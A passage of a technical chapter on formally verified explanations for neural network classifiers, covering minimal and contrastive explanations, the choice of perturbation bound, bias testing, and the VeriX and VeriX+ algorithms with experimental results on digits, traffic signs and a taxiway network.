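In the example, either x₁ or x₃ is enough to hit {x₁, x₃}, but both are needed to hit {x₁} and {x₃}. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that, by the duality, a feature belongs to some minimal explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. The second feature, x₂, appears in none of these sets, so it isn't needed either to secure this prediction or to overturn it.

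Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this duality in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* for the case where free features can take any value. They took it from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty devices. Reiter's method finds sets of components that cannot all be working, and a diagnosis must include at least one component from each set. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* that the duality still holds when ε limits how much the features can change.

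Any feature that can change the prediction by itself belongs to every verified explanation. Bassan and Katz use this to judge how close an explanation is to the smallest possible size. If five features can each change the prediction alone, every explanation has at least five features, so a minimal explanation with seven is at most 7/5 the size of the smallest one, even if the smallest one is unknown.

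### How large a change to allow

The same prediction can have different explanations depending on ε. Huang and Marques-Silva use a classifier that predicts class 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and class 0 otherwise. The features can be any real numbers, and the input is (1, 1, 1). If each free feature can move by up to ε, the explanations are as follows.

| ε | Minimal explanations | Contrastive explanations |
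|---|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | the empty set | none |
| above 1/3, up to 0.4 | {x₁}, {x₂}, {x₃} | {x₁, x₂, x₃} |
| above 0.4, up to 0.5 | {x₁}, {x₂, x₃} | {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃} |
| above 0.5, up to 1 | {x₁} | {x₁} |
| above 1, up to 2 | {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃} | {x₁}, {x₂, x₃} |
| above 2 | {x₁, x₂, x₃} | {x₁}, {x₂}, {x₃} |

At ε = 0.45, for instance, x₁ can fall to 0.55, which brings 4x₁ down to 2.2. If x₂ and x₃ both stay at 1, their sum is 2 and the prediction holds. If one of them can also vary, the sum can reach 2.45 and the prediction changes.

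An explanation that holds for one allowed distance ε also holds for every smaller ε, so the smallest explanation never gets smaller as ε increases. The number of minimal explanations can fall, however. It drops from three to one in the table, although Huang and Marques-Silva write that it never falls as ε increases.

In the first row, ε is too small. The empty explanation means that no allowed change can alter the prediction, even when every feature is free to change. This is a strong guarantee, but it doesn't identify any feature as the reason for the prediction. The program in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) checks for this case first and reports that ε is too small. The last row shows the opposite problem, where the explanation is the whole input, as with the film review.

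Between these extremes, there is no mathematical reason to prefer any particular ε. Wu proposes computing explanations for a range of values and colouring each pixel by the largest change it tolerates, so that users can choose. A better basis for the choice is a fact about the application, such as how much a sensor reading varies when nothing important has changed. Wu used 5 per cent for the taxiway pictures, to represent modest changes such as differences in brightness due to weather. A proof for 5 per cent per pixel covers an even brightening of the free pixels by up to 5 per cent, because that is one of the allowed combinations of changes, but it does not cover a hard shadow across the centreline.

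A single ε also works poorly when features have different units. If a network represents ages from 0 to 100 on a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.05 lets a patient's age vary by up to five years. The same ε can raise a yes-or-no answer encoded as 0 to at most 0.05, which is not a valid answer and falls short of 1, the opposite answer. Such features need their own range.

### How to prove an explanation false

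In Wu's dermatology example, the explanation is that only the patient's lesions count, but skin tone also affects the diagnosis. Under the definition, "only the lesions count" means that the lesion features form a verified explanation. A verifier can test this by holding those features fixed while skin tone and every other feature vary. If it returns a patient with the same lesions and a different diagnosis, the explanation is false.

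This counterexample may differ from the original patient in age as well as skin tone, so it does not show that skin tone caused the change in diagnosis. A narrower query can fix every other feature and check whether changing skin tone alone can change the diagnosis. If it can, skin tone is a contrastive explanation by itself, and by the duality it belongs to every verified explanation of this diagnosis.

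La Malfa and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general test. They call a decision biased if changing protected features alone can alter it, and they proved that a decision is biased exactly when every explanation of it contains at least one protected feature. They tried the test on film reviews, treating the names of people and characters as protected because a name should not decide whether a review is positive. For two reviews, every explanation contained a name. In one of these cases, though, each free word could vary within a box around its 375 nearest words, a very large region that makes such a finding more likely.

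Seeing skin tone in one explanation is not enough for a dermatologist to conclude that the network is biased, although Wu suggests that bias could be discovered this way. In the three-input network, {x₃} is a minimal explanation even though changing x₃ alone never alters the prediction. If even one verified explanation omits skin tone, however, then changing skin tone alone within the allowed range cannot change this patient's diagnosis. Skin tone could still matter in combination with other features, or for another patient.

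A careless or dishonest developer could also hide the bias by choosing too narrow an allowed range. Wu's example divides skin tones into three groups (types I–II, III–IV and V–VI on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use). Suppose the model represents them as 0, 0.5 and 1. With ε = 0.1, the allowed change is too small to move any patient to another group, so a verifier might correctly prove an explanation that omits skin tone even if the model is badly biased. A reader has to check the range for skin tone before relying on the proof. If the model works from photographs, skin tone is spread over thousands of pixels instead of being a single feature, so the test needs a region that describes how a change of skin tone would alter all those pixels together.

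### What the definition leaves out

A verified explanation is an unranked set of features, so a feature that only just belongs in it counts the same as one that dominates the prediction. Izza and Marques-Silva point to proposals for computing many explanations of the same prediction and using them to score features, which brings back a kind of attribution, but one based on proved facts.

The definition also depends only on which class the network assigns to each input, not on how it computes that class. A network with no hidden neurons that outputs x₁ − x₃ + 0.25 as the margin of class A makes the same prediction as the three-input network on every input, so it has the same verified explanations. Finding out how the network arrives at its answer requires examining its internal computation.

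The guarantee holds only within the verified region. If the free features may change by up to 5 per cent, it does not cover a change of 6 per cent. The fixed features are even more restrictive, because their values must stay exactly the same. A proof that fixes a patient's blood pressure at 120 does not cover a patient with a reading of 121. Another photograph will almost never match the first in all the fixed pixels, so for images a verified explanation in practice covers only one picture and artificial variations of it.

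Finally, the definition treats every combination of values in the region as possible. As with Kernel SHAP, the free features may describe people who could not exist. This never makes a verified explanation false, because a claim about all inputs includes the realistic ones. But the prediction must also stay the same for the impossible ones, so the verifier may have to fix extra features. The problem is worse for contrastive explanations, because a single impossible person with a different prediction is enough to produce one.

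### Ruling out impossible inputs

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, propose adding background knowledge as constraints. Let φ(x′) mean that x′ obeys all the known rules about the data. The condition then becomes

if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S, and φ(x′) holds, then class(x′) = class(x)

Their version lets the free features take any value that the rules permit, but one can add the limit ε in the same way.

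An example adapted from theirs shows the effect. A simple model predicts a high income for anyone who is married. Among the rest, it predicts a low income for men whose family role is not "husband" and a high income for everyone else. It therefore predicts a low income for a separated man whose role is "not in family". The only minimal explanation is his marital status, family role and sex together, because changing any one of them can change the prediction. We can then add two rules: a man who is "not in family" is separated, and a husband is married. With these rules, his sex and family role are enough to explain the prediction, since they imply that he is separated. His sex and marital status are also enough, since a separated man cannot be a husband.

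The contrastive explanations get larger instead. Without the rules, marital status alone is a contrastive explanation, but it relies on a married man whose role is "not in family". With the rules, his marital status and family role have to change together. Yu and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. Every explanation found without background knowledge contains one that is minimal with it, and every contrastive explanation found with background knowledge contains one that is minimal without it. The duality between the two kinds of explanation still holds when background knowledge is used.

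The tests covered three types of model, including small neural networks with weights of only +1 or −1. For the networks trained on American census data, background knowledge cut the average size of the smallest explanation from 7.5 features to 3. It increased the average size of the smallest contrastive explanation from 1.4 features to about 2.2.

The guarantee now depends on how accurate the rules are. Yu and colleagues used a program to extract about 2,000 rules per dataset from the training data, and the average rule was over 99 per cent accurate on new data. With so many rules, a new person can still easily break one, and the proof does not cover anyone who does. These may be the people the model treats worst, because the training data contained nobody like them. As a partial safeguard, the method lists the rules each explanation depends on, so a reader can reject the explanation if a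 rule looks wrong. The approach works for tables with named columns but is much harder to apply to photographs, because nobody knows how to write down the rules that separate a realistic picture from an arbitrary pattern of pixels.

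## Building a verified explanation feature by feature

A verifier can test a proposed explanation with a single query, but the 784 pixels of a digit picture form far too many sets to test each one. VeriX, which Wu presented with Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, finds a verified explanation with one check per pixel. It uses the verifier Marabou.

The basic procedure is older than VeriX. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) traces it to a method logicians use to reduce a contradictory set of formulas to a smaller set that is still contradictory. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the VeriX team, calls it "well-known but naive". VeriX applied it to images in which every pixel can change slightly, and added a way to choose the order in which it checks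 the pixels.

### The loop

VeriX starts with every feature fixed at its actual value. It then does the following with each feature in turn.

1. It lets this feature vary by up to ε, together with all the features it has already freed. Every other feature stays fixed.
2. It runs the verifier on the claim that the prediction stays the same.
3. If the verifier proves the claim, VeriX frees the feature for good. If the verifier finds a counterexample, VeriX keeps the feature fixed for good and stores the counterexample. If the verifier gives up, VeriX also keeps the feature fixed.

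The features that are still fixed at the end are the explanation.

For a classifier with ten classes, each check can take up to nine queries, one for each other class that might score higher than the predicted one. VeriX can leave a pixel out of the explanation only after the verifier has ruled out all nine classes, whereas one counterexample is enough to keep it in.

The three-input network from the previous two sections is small enough to run the loop on by hand. For the input (1, 1, 0), it predicts class A with a margin of 1.5. Each free feature can take any value from 0 to 1. The loop goes through the features in the order x₂, x₃, x₁, as follows.

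| Feature examined | Free during the check | Margin of class A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | x₂ | always 1.5 | proved, so x₂ becomes free |
| x₃ | x₂, x₃ | 1.5 − x₃, so at least 0.5 | proved, so x₃ becomes free |
| x₁ | x₁, x₂, x₃ | −1.5 at (0, 1, 1) | counterexample, so x₁ stays fixed |

The explanation is {x₁}. If VeriX instead checks the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, the margin is x₁ + 0.5 during the first two checks. This is never below 0.5, so VeriX frees x₁ and x₂. The last check again fails at (0, 1, 1), so the explanation is {x₃}. Both results are correct because this prediction has two minimal explanations, and the order determines which one the loop finds in a given run.

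VeriX must let the new feature vary together with the ones it has already freed, because any single feature of this network can vary alone without changing the prediction. A program that tested the features separately would therefore free all three and return the empty set as the explanation. That would be wrong, because the prediction changes at (0, 1, 1).

### Why the explanation is true

The proof shows that, throughout the loop, the features freed so far cannot change the prediction, even when they all vary at once. Before the first check no feature is free, so the only allowed input is the original one and the claim is trivially true. VeriX frees a feature only after the verifier has proved the claim for the larger set. When VeriX keeps a feature, the set of free features stays the same, so the claim still holds. The claim therefore holds when the loop ends. Every feature is then either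 free or in the explanation, so the claim matches the definition of a verified explanation.

This argument relies only on the verifier's "proved" answers, so the verifier has to be sound but doesn't have to be complete. The last "proved" answer is enough on its own, because it covers the final set of free features and so implies all the earlier ones. Someone who doubts an explanation of a digit can repeat that one check with a different verifier, or request a checkable proof of it, and ignore the other 783 checks.

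### Why no feature can be dropped

Minimality requires a complete verifier, one that finds a counterexample whenever it cannot prove the claim. With such a verifier, VeriX keeps a feature in the explanation only when the verifier finds an input that changes the prediction and differs from the original only in that feature and ones already freed. VeriX never fixes a feature again after freeing it, so those features are still free at the end. Dropping any feature from the finished explanation would therefore allow its counterexample again, and the guarantee would fail.

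Dropping several features at once does not help, because it only allows more inputs. For the same reason, VeriX never has to return to a feature it has kept, so one pass is enough. The resulting explanation is minimal, but not necessarily the smallest possible.

Minimality is even easier to confirm than truth and requires no verifier. For each feature in the explanation, a user can run the network on the stored counterexample, check that the prediction differs, and compare the counterexample with the original input to confirm that only permitted features changed.

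The stored counterexamples are also counterfactuals, since each is a concrete altered input with a different prediction. For one digit, Wu marked the pixels whose counterfactuals the network classified as an 8, a 5 or a 2, which gives a rough idea of what each pixel helps to rule out. It is rough partly because the verifier stops at the first rival class for which it finds a counterexample, so a pixel marked "8" might also have produced a 5. A counterfactual can also change many pixels besides the one it is stored with. In the three-input network, VeriX stores (0, 1, 1) with x₁ in one order and with x₃ in the other, but this input changes both features, and neither change is enough alone. A user can still conclude that the change to the kept feature was necessary, because without it the input would contradict the verifier's earlier proof about the freed features.

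### What happens when the verifier gives up

Replacing the exact checks with simple interval bounds shows what an incomplete verifier does to the result.

With only x₂ free, h₁ lies between 1 and 2, h₂ lies between 0 and 1, and h₃ is 0. The margin is at least 1 − 1 − 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, so VeriX frees x₂. With x₂ and x₃ free, the interval bound on the margin is −0.5, as shown in the section on verifiers. The true minimum is 0.5, but the interval method cannot prove it, so VeriX keeps x₃. It then tries freeing x₁ and x₂ together, with x₃ fixed at 0. Here h₁ can be as low as 0 and h₂ as high as 1, so the bound is again −0.5 and VeriX also keeps x₁.

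When VeriX checks the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, the bound with only x₁ free is 0.5, so VeriX frees x₁. With x₁ and x₂ free, the bound is again −0.5, so VeriX keeps x₂. The last check, with x₁ and x₃ free, fails because a counterexample exists.

| Order | Exact checks | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | {x₁} | {x₁, x₃} |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | {x₃} | {x₂, x₃} |

Soundness guarantees that both interval explanations are true, but neither is minimal. The one in the bottom row is also misleading because it includes x₂, which cancels out of the margin and does not affect the prediction anywhere in the region. A reader who sees x₂ in a verified explanation will naturally assume that it matters.

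Wu found the same effect on real networks. When a bound-propagation method replaced the complete search, the loop ran faster but the explanations were generally larger.

A time limit makes a complete verifier incomplete in the same way. De Palma and colleagues run the loop on a network trained on breast cancer data, with nine features and an ε of 0.6. The verifier proves that the first five features can vary together and finds a counterexample for the sixth. It runs out of time on the seventh, clears the eighth, and runs out of time again on the ninth. The explanation consists of features 6, 7 and 9, but only feature 6 comes with evidence that it belongs there. (The network has just four hidden neurons, which allow at most 16 cases, so the time limit in this demonstration was presumably very tight.)

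The minimality argument still works for each feature separately. Feature 6 has a counterexample, so it must stay in the explanation, but features 7 and 9 may be unnecessary. The explanation should therefore mark which features have a counterexample and which were kept only because the verifier stopped before reaching an answer.

### Choosing the order

The order also affects the size of the explanation. Suppose a network has no hidden neurons, so the effects of the features add up. The predicted class leads by 1, and the four features can lower this lead by at most 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. If VeriX goes from the weakest feature to the strongest, it frees the first three, which together can lower the lead by 0.7. The fourth would bring the total to 1.6, so it stays fixed and the explanation has one feature. If VeriX starts with the strongest feature, it frees that one but cannot free any of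 the others, because even 0.9 + 0.2 is more than 1. That explanation has three features. Both explanations are minimal, but a reader would much prefer the shorter one.

For a network like this, going through the features from weakest to strongest always gives a smallest explanation. With hidden neurons this is no longer guaranteed, because the effect of one feature can depend on the others, but the order is still a sensible rule of thumb.

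VeriX estimates each feature's strength by changing it alone and running the network once. In symbols, the sensitivity of feature i is

f_c(x) − f_c(x with xᵢ replaced by T(xᵢ))

where f_c is the score of the predicted class. For traffic signs, T sets the pixel to 0, which Wu calls deletion. This would not work for digits, because most of their pixels are black and have the value 0 already. For digits, T therefore reverses the pixel, turning x into 1 − x, so that black becomes white. VeriX then examines the features from the least sensitive to the most sensitive.

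In the three-input network, reversing x₂ leaves the margin at 1.5, while reversing x₁ or x₃ lowers it to 0.5, so VeriX would examine x₂ first. This order helps even with interval bounds. The useless feature, x₂, ended up in an explanation only when it was examined after x₁, because by then the region had grown too large for interval bounds to handle. If VeriX examines x₂ first, it frees x₂ whatever the order of the other two.

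The order affects only the size of the explanation. A poor estimate of sensitivity cannot make an explanation false, because the verifier still has to approve every feature that VeriX frees. VeriX can therefore order features by a quick, unproven score that would be risky as an explanation on its own.

However, sensitivity ignores ε. Reversing a black pixel changes it by 1, which is twenty times as much as an ε of 5 per cent allows, and a neuron that reacts to the large change may not react to the small one. Deletion also changes a bright pixel far more than a dark one, although both can vary by the same ε, so it underestimates the influence of dark pixels. Wu and colleagues later replaced sensitivity with an estimate that takes ε into account.

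### Results on digits and traffic signs

Wu tested VeriX on MNIST digits with an ε of 5 per cent and on GTSRB traffic signs with an ε of 0.5 per cent. On the usual 255-level brightness scale, that is about 13 levels for digits and just over one for signs. Each check had a limit of 300 seconds. The table gives the average size of an explanation and the average time to compute it.

| Method | Digits: pixels | Digits: seconds | Signs: pixels | Signs: seconds |
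|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, ordered by sensitivity | 180.6 | 175 | 357.0 | 854 |
| VeriX, random order | 294.2 | 157 | 383.5 | 814 |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 13 | 557.7 | 26 |

On average, a digit explanation contained 23 per cent of the picture. The 175 seconds average about 0.22 seconds per pixel, although some checks are harder than others. Early checks let only a few pixels vary, which leaves most neurons in one state, while late checks let hundreds vary together.

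If VeriX finished a digit in less than 300 seconds, no check can have reached the time limit, so the explanation should be truly minimal. This doesn't follow for the traffic signs, whose runs averaged 854 seconds, long enough for one or two checks to have timed out.

Ordering the pixels by sensitivity gave digit explanations 39 per cent smaller than a random order did, but took slightly longer. The extra time makes sense because a smaller explanation frees more pixels, and freeing each one requires a proof against every rival class. Wu also ran the loop in 100 random orders for each of ten digits, and the sensitivity order almost always gave a smaller explanation than any of them.

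The gain was only 7 per cent for traffic signs. Wu and colleagues saw a similar contrast between digits and signs when they ran two other explanation programs on newly trained networks. On digits, a program that used a sensitivity order kept 176 pixels on average, and one that took the pixels in sequence kept 265. On signs, they kept 464 and 461. The programs also searched in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order, but it suggests that the sensitivity order is of little use for traffic signs. Deletion's bias against dark pixels may be part of the reason.

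The comparison with Anchors favours VeriX less than the table suggests. Anchors can only keep or release whole superpixels, so its explanations are bound to be large. Its rules are also meant to hold for most completely new backgrounds, whereas a VeriX explanation holds for every change of up to 5 or 0.5 per cent per pixel. VeriX's explanations would also fail the earlier test with new backgrounds, as Anchors' rules did, because a new background changes pixels by far more than ε.

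LIME was even faster than Anchors, but the size of its explanations is harder to compare because the user sets the maximum number of patches. Wu and colleagues report that their improved version of VeriX produced much smaller explanations than either LIME or Anchors.

The average explanation size depends heavily on the network. Wu and colleagues reran the original VeriX procedure on new networks, using the first 100 test pictures and excluding any for which no allowed change could alter the prediction. The average digit explanation had 187 pixels for a fully connected network, in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer, and 106 for a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights to every part of the picture. Both tests used the same ε, so the difference came from the networks.

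On small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, with an ε of 1 per cent, the explanations averaged 589 of the 1,024 pixels for a fully connected network and 665 for a convolutional one. An explanation that covers more than half of the photograph is correct but does little to narrow down what the prediction depends on.

Wu also used random orders to produce ten explanations of one picture and kept only the pixels that all ten shared. This can highlight pixels that are hard to do without, but the shared pixels are not themselves a verified explanation. In the three-input network, the explanations {x₁} and {x₃} share no features, and fixing no features does not guarantee the network's output.

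### Why black pixels belong in the explanation of a digit

The explanations of digits include many pixels from the black background, as in the earlier example of a 2.

A black pixel can affect the prediction if it is allowed to brighten. A neuron multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, so a pixel with brightness 0 adds nothing to the neuron's input, however large its weight. But with an ε of 5 per cent, its brightness can rise to 0.05. If 400 black pixels are free to change and each has a weight of 0.1, together they can raise the neuron's input by 400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2, which may well be enough to change the prediction. If it is, VeriX must keep some of them fixed.

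Attribution methods can completely miss a prediction's dependence on black pixels. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of exactly 0, in every picture and for every network, because the pixel does not differ from the baseline. The zeros are correct as an account of how the strokes raised the score above that of a black picture, but they are wrong as a measure of which pixels the prediction depends on.

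Wu interprets the black pixels as evidence that the network relies on the absence of strokes to rule out other digits. This is plausible, but the proofs only cover a faint brightening of many pixels at once, not a white stroke on a black background. A developer can look at the stored counterfactual to see whether the faint changes form the outline of a 0 or a scattered pattern that happens to raise the score for 0. A scattered pattern would show that the network reacts to meaningless patterns, which is useful to know but is a different finding from Wu's interpretation.

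The explanations for traffic signs were less scattered across the background than those for digits. The explanation contained the arrow for a "keep right" sign and the number for a speed limit sign, and VeriX freed most of the pixels outside the sign. The signs for road works and no passing show irregular dark shapes on white, and Wu found the essential pixels in the white area around the shapes. Wu attributes the greater scatter in the digit explanations to the same reliance on absent strokes. But the two cases also differ in network type (convolutional for the signs, fully connected for the digits) and in ε, which was ten times as large for the digits, so there may be other causes.

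### The taxiing aircraft

The taxiway network, which estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline, receives images of 27 by 54 pixels, or 1,458 features. Wu used an ε of 5 per cent, and in each check the verifier had to prove that the estimate could not change by more than δ.

The explanations mostly contained the centreline, because the network has to measure the distance from it. They also traced the more distant line along the taxiway. Less expectedly, they included the bottom middle of the picture, even where it showed only bare tarmac. Wu explains this in the same way as the black pixels of the digits. If the centreline had appeared there, the aircraft would have been in a different position, so its absence is also informative.

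The explanation includes the painted lines and leaves out most of the scenery. This partly answers the developers' question of whether the network uses the lines or something that only appeared alongside them in training. But the answer applies only to the pictures that VeriX explained. VeriX also returns just one minimal explanation for each picture, and there may be many, so a region outside that explanation could still belong to another.

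No real aircraft was involved in the task, although Wu describes it as a real-world scenario. The task comes from *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* by Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), who took the pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane 11. Their own network steered a simulated Cessna along a taxiway at 5 metres per second, using one picture of 8 by 16 pixels per second. In 400 runs under different clouds and at different times of day, the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centre after 20 seconds and never much more than a metre.

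Julian and colleagues then searched for sequences of small disturbances that would make the aircraft leave the taxiway. For each picture, they used Marabou to find the disturbance that changed the steering command most. When each pixel could change by up to 2.8 per cent of the brightness range, a sequence of 26 disturbed pictures pushed the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centre. At 2.7 per cent, the search found no such sequence. Random disturbances of up to 3.5 per cent never moved the aircraft more than 5 metres from the centre, another example of how poorly random sampling represents the worst case.

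One of the less obvious sequences steered the aircraft right and then sharply left, so that it crossed the centreline in the gap between two painted dashes, where the network was easiest to mislead. The disturbances also darkened the lines at the taxiway's edges. The explanations from VeriX also point to the painted lines, but they were for a different network, so the agreement is only modest support.

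A verified explanation cannot exclude failures of this kind. It fixes the most important pixels at their exact values, but the disturbances changed those pixels too. It also limits the error only for each picture separately. If δ is half a metre, the guarantee allows an error of half a metre in the same direction every second, and an aircraft steered by such estimates can drift a long way. To prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway, a verifier would have to analyse the network, the steering and the aircraft's motion together. Julian and colleagues considered that intractable for camera images in a realistic environment.

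Wu and colleagues have since trained a transformer to estimate the same distance. With an ε of 1 per cent, the original VeriX loop took about 12 minutes per picture, and its explanations averaged 150 pixels. In their example, the transformer's explanation is more compact than the fully connected network's.

### How small the networks are

All of these networks are tiny. According to De Palma and colleagues, researchers have computed minimal explanations only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU neurons. The taxiway network of Julian and colleagues had 32 ReLU neurons because its designers used as few as they could, partly to make verification faster. For larger networks with many features, the loop still returns true explanations, but so many checks run out of time that the explanations may not be minimal.

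Small networks also tend to be less accurate. Wu and colleagues' new fully connected digit network classified 93.8 per cent of test digits correctly, while ordinary networks have exceeded 99 per cent on the same collection for many years. A developer who wants a minimal explanation may therefore have to accept a less accurate classifier.

Adding pixels to the input means the loop needs more checks, and adding neurons to the network makes each check slower, in the worst case exponentially. If every check ran to the 300-second limit, explaining a single digit could take 65 hours. De Palma and colleagues tried the standard approach on digit and photograph networks with about 230,000 ReLU neurons, allowing 60 seconds per query. After several hours per picture, the verifier had found no counterexamples. For one digit they show, the explanation covered a large part of the picture and did not distinguish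 the pixels that were needed from those included only because time had run out.

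## Making verified explanations smaller and faster

The time VeriX needs for one explanation is roughly the number of verifier queries multiplied by the average time per query. A 32-by-32-pixel image of a traffic sign takes 1,024 checks of up to nine queries each. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) ran VeriX on a small convolutional network for such signs. Each image took about 32 minutes, and the average explanation still contained 569 of the 1,024 pixels.

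Newer methods make fewer or faster queries, and several also produce smaller explanations. VeriX+, the improved version of VeriX that Wu and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026, mainly reduces the number of queries.

### A better order

VeriX orders pixels by the effect of deleting or reversing them, so its ordering ignores ε. For each pixel, VeriX+ uses bound propagation to find a guaranteed lower limit on the predicted class's score when that pixel varies by up to ε and the others stay fixed. It computes these limits in parallel and starts with the pixels that have the highest limits.

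Suppose a pixel of brightness 0.9 adds to the predicted class's score with a weight of 1, and a pixel of brightness 0.1 does so with a weight of 5. Deleting them lowers the score by 0.9 and 0.5 respectively, so VeriX would rank the first pixel as more important. But if each pixel's brightness can change by at most ε = 0.01, the first pixel can lower the score by only 0.01 and the second by 0.05, and VeriX+ correctly ranks the second as more important.

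De Palma and colleagues object that this ranking ignores the rival classes. A change that lowers the scores of the predicted class and all its rivals equally is harmless, but VeriX+ counts it as harmful. De Palma and colleagues' program, FaVeX, instead ranks pixels by the lower bound on the margin, which must be above zero for verification to succeed. This is the more logical choice, though Wu and colleagues report that ranking by the predicted class's lower bound worked best in their tests.

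An attribution method can also supply the order. Bassan and colleagues tried this on images of digits. Explanations averaged 153 pixels with VeriX's sensitivity order, 176 with an order based on Shapley values, and 231 when the program took the pixels in sequence.

### Testing pixels in batches

VeriX+ splits the ordered list of pixels in half and checks whether all the pixels in the first half can vary together. If they can, it frees them all after a single check and moves on to the second half. If they can't, it splits that half again, and so on down to single pixels.

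Take eight pixels, of which only the last has to stay fixed. VeriX+ makes these checks:

| Pixels checked | Result |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | proved, so all four become free |
| 5–8 | counterexample |
| 5–6 | proved, so both become free |
| 7–8 | counterexample |
| 7 | proved, so it becomes free |
| 8 | counterexample, so it stays fixed |

That is six checks instead of eight. With 1,024 pixels, if again only the last one has to stay fixed, the same procedure takes 20 checks instead of 1,024. But if every pixel has to stay fixed, every batch fails, and VeriX+ makes 1,535 checks while the original loop makes 1,024. Batches therefore save checks when the pixels that can vary come in long runs, and a good order produces such runs by putting those pixels first.

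If the verifier settles every check, VeriX+ finds the same explanation as the original loop would with the same pixel order. A prediction that can't change while a whole batch of pixels varies also can't change while only part of the batch varies, so the original loop would have freed the same pixels one at a time. When a batch fails, VeriX+ keeps splitting it, and it keeps a pixel in the explanation only when it has evidence that freeing that specific pixel could change the prediction.

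Wu and colleagues also adapted QuickXplain, an algorithm Ulrich Junker published in 2004 for finding the cause of a conflict among constraints. When the first half fails, QuickXplain tries the second half before splitting the first. If the second half succeeds, the program frees it immediately. This in effect moves those pixels forward in the order, so the explanation can differ from the original loop's. For 1,024 pixels, this variant makes between 11 and 2,046 checks.

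VeriX+ also saves time by ordering the queries within each check. A single counterexample ends a check, so VeriX+ starts with the rival class that has the highest score on the original picture, because small changes are most likely to turn the prediction into that class. This ordering doesn't speed up checks that find no counterexample.

The table gives averages for the first 100 test pictures, excluding those where no allowed change could alter the prediction. The allowed changes were up to 5 per cent for digits and 1 per cent for traffic signs and photographs.

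| Network | VeriX: pixels | VeriX: seconds | VeriX+ with halved batches: pixels | VeriX+ with halved batches: seconds | VeriX+ with QuickXplain: pixels | VeriX+ with QuickXplain: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 186.7 | 92.3 | 179.5 | 28.4 | 179.0 | 32.2 |
| Digits, convolutional | 105.7 | 439.2 | 100.8 | 42.0 | 100.6 | 47.4 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 529.4 | 614.9 | 333.6 | 149.7 | 333.4 | 196.1 |
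| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569.0 | 1,897.6 | 355.8 | 251.0 | 355.3 | 330.1 |
| Photographs, fully connected | 588.9 | 438.0 | 465.8 | 238.8 | 465.7 | 316.9 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 664.8 | 1,617.0 | 553.5 | 371.1 | 552.8 | 482.2 |

On the convolutional traffic sign network, explanations shrank by 38 per cent, from 569.0 pixels to 355.3 with QuickXplain, and almost all of the reduction came from the new order. The explanations of digits barely shrank. Wu and colleagues suspect these were already close to the smallest possible size.

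Most of the time savings came from the batches. On the convolutional digit network, trying the most likely rival first cut the time from 439 to 399 seconds, batches cut it to 46, and the new order cut it to 42. QuickXplain helps mainly with the old order, where it reduced the explanations for the convolutional traffic sign network from 569 to 506 pixels. With the new order, it saves less than one pixel on every network and takes 13 to 33 per cent longer.

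The digit and traffic sign networks in these tests have only 20 ReLU neurons each, and the traffic sign networks distinguish the ten most common of 43 signs. A single check on such a network is quick, so reducing the number of checks helps a great deal. On a larger network, one check can run for minutes, so making each check easier matters more.

### Proving the explanation on a smaller network

Bassan and colleagues replace the network with a smaller one for most of the checks. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's score.

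To build the smaller network, the program first computes the range of every neuron's output over the region being checked. It then looks for neurons that behave alike. For example, the output of a sigmoid neuron levels off near 0 and 1, so in a small region many sigmoid neurons may always output nearly 1. The program removes such neurons and adds the range of their combined contribution to the next layer.

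For example, in the three-input network from the earlier sections, the margin for class A is y = h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + 0.5. The input is (1, 1, 0), and the free features can take any value from 0 to 1. The program examines the features in the order x₂, x₃, x₁. Suppose the small network keeps only h₁ and replaces h₂ and h₃ with their ranges.

1. With x₂ free, h₂ lies between 0 and 1 and h₃ is 0. The margin is at least (1 + x₂) − 1 − 0 + 0.5, which is never below 0.5. The program frees x₂, having analysed only one neuron.
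2. With x₂ and x₃ free, h₂ lies between 0 and 2. The lower bound on the margin is now (1 + x₂) − 2 − 0 + 0.5, which falls to −0.5 at x₂ = 0. The small network therefore offers an input such as (1, 0, 1) as a counterexample. But the original network still predicts A for this input, with a margin of 0.5, so the counterexample is spurious. It arose only because the small network allowed h₂ to be 2 when x₂ was 0.
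3. The program restores h₂ and repeats the check. The margin is now exactly 1.5 − x₃, which is at least 0.5, so the program frees x₃.
4. With all three features free, h₃ lies between 0 and 1, and the lower bound is x₁ − x₃ − 0.5. It is lowest at x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1. The program runs the original network on (0, 1, 1) and gets a margin of −1.5. This counterexample is real, so x₁ stays fixed.

The explanation is {x₁}, as before, but the verifier never had to analyse all three neurons at once.

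The proof also holds for the original network because its scores always stay within the small network's ranges. Both networks start from the same input. If the original neurons' outputs in one layer lie within the small network's ranges, so do the outputs in the next layer, because the small network includes every contribution that the removed neurons could make. The same is therefore true of every layer, including the final scores. So if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every rival, the original network makes the same prediction throughout the region.

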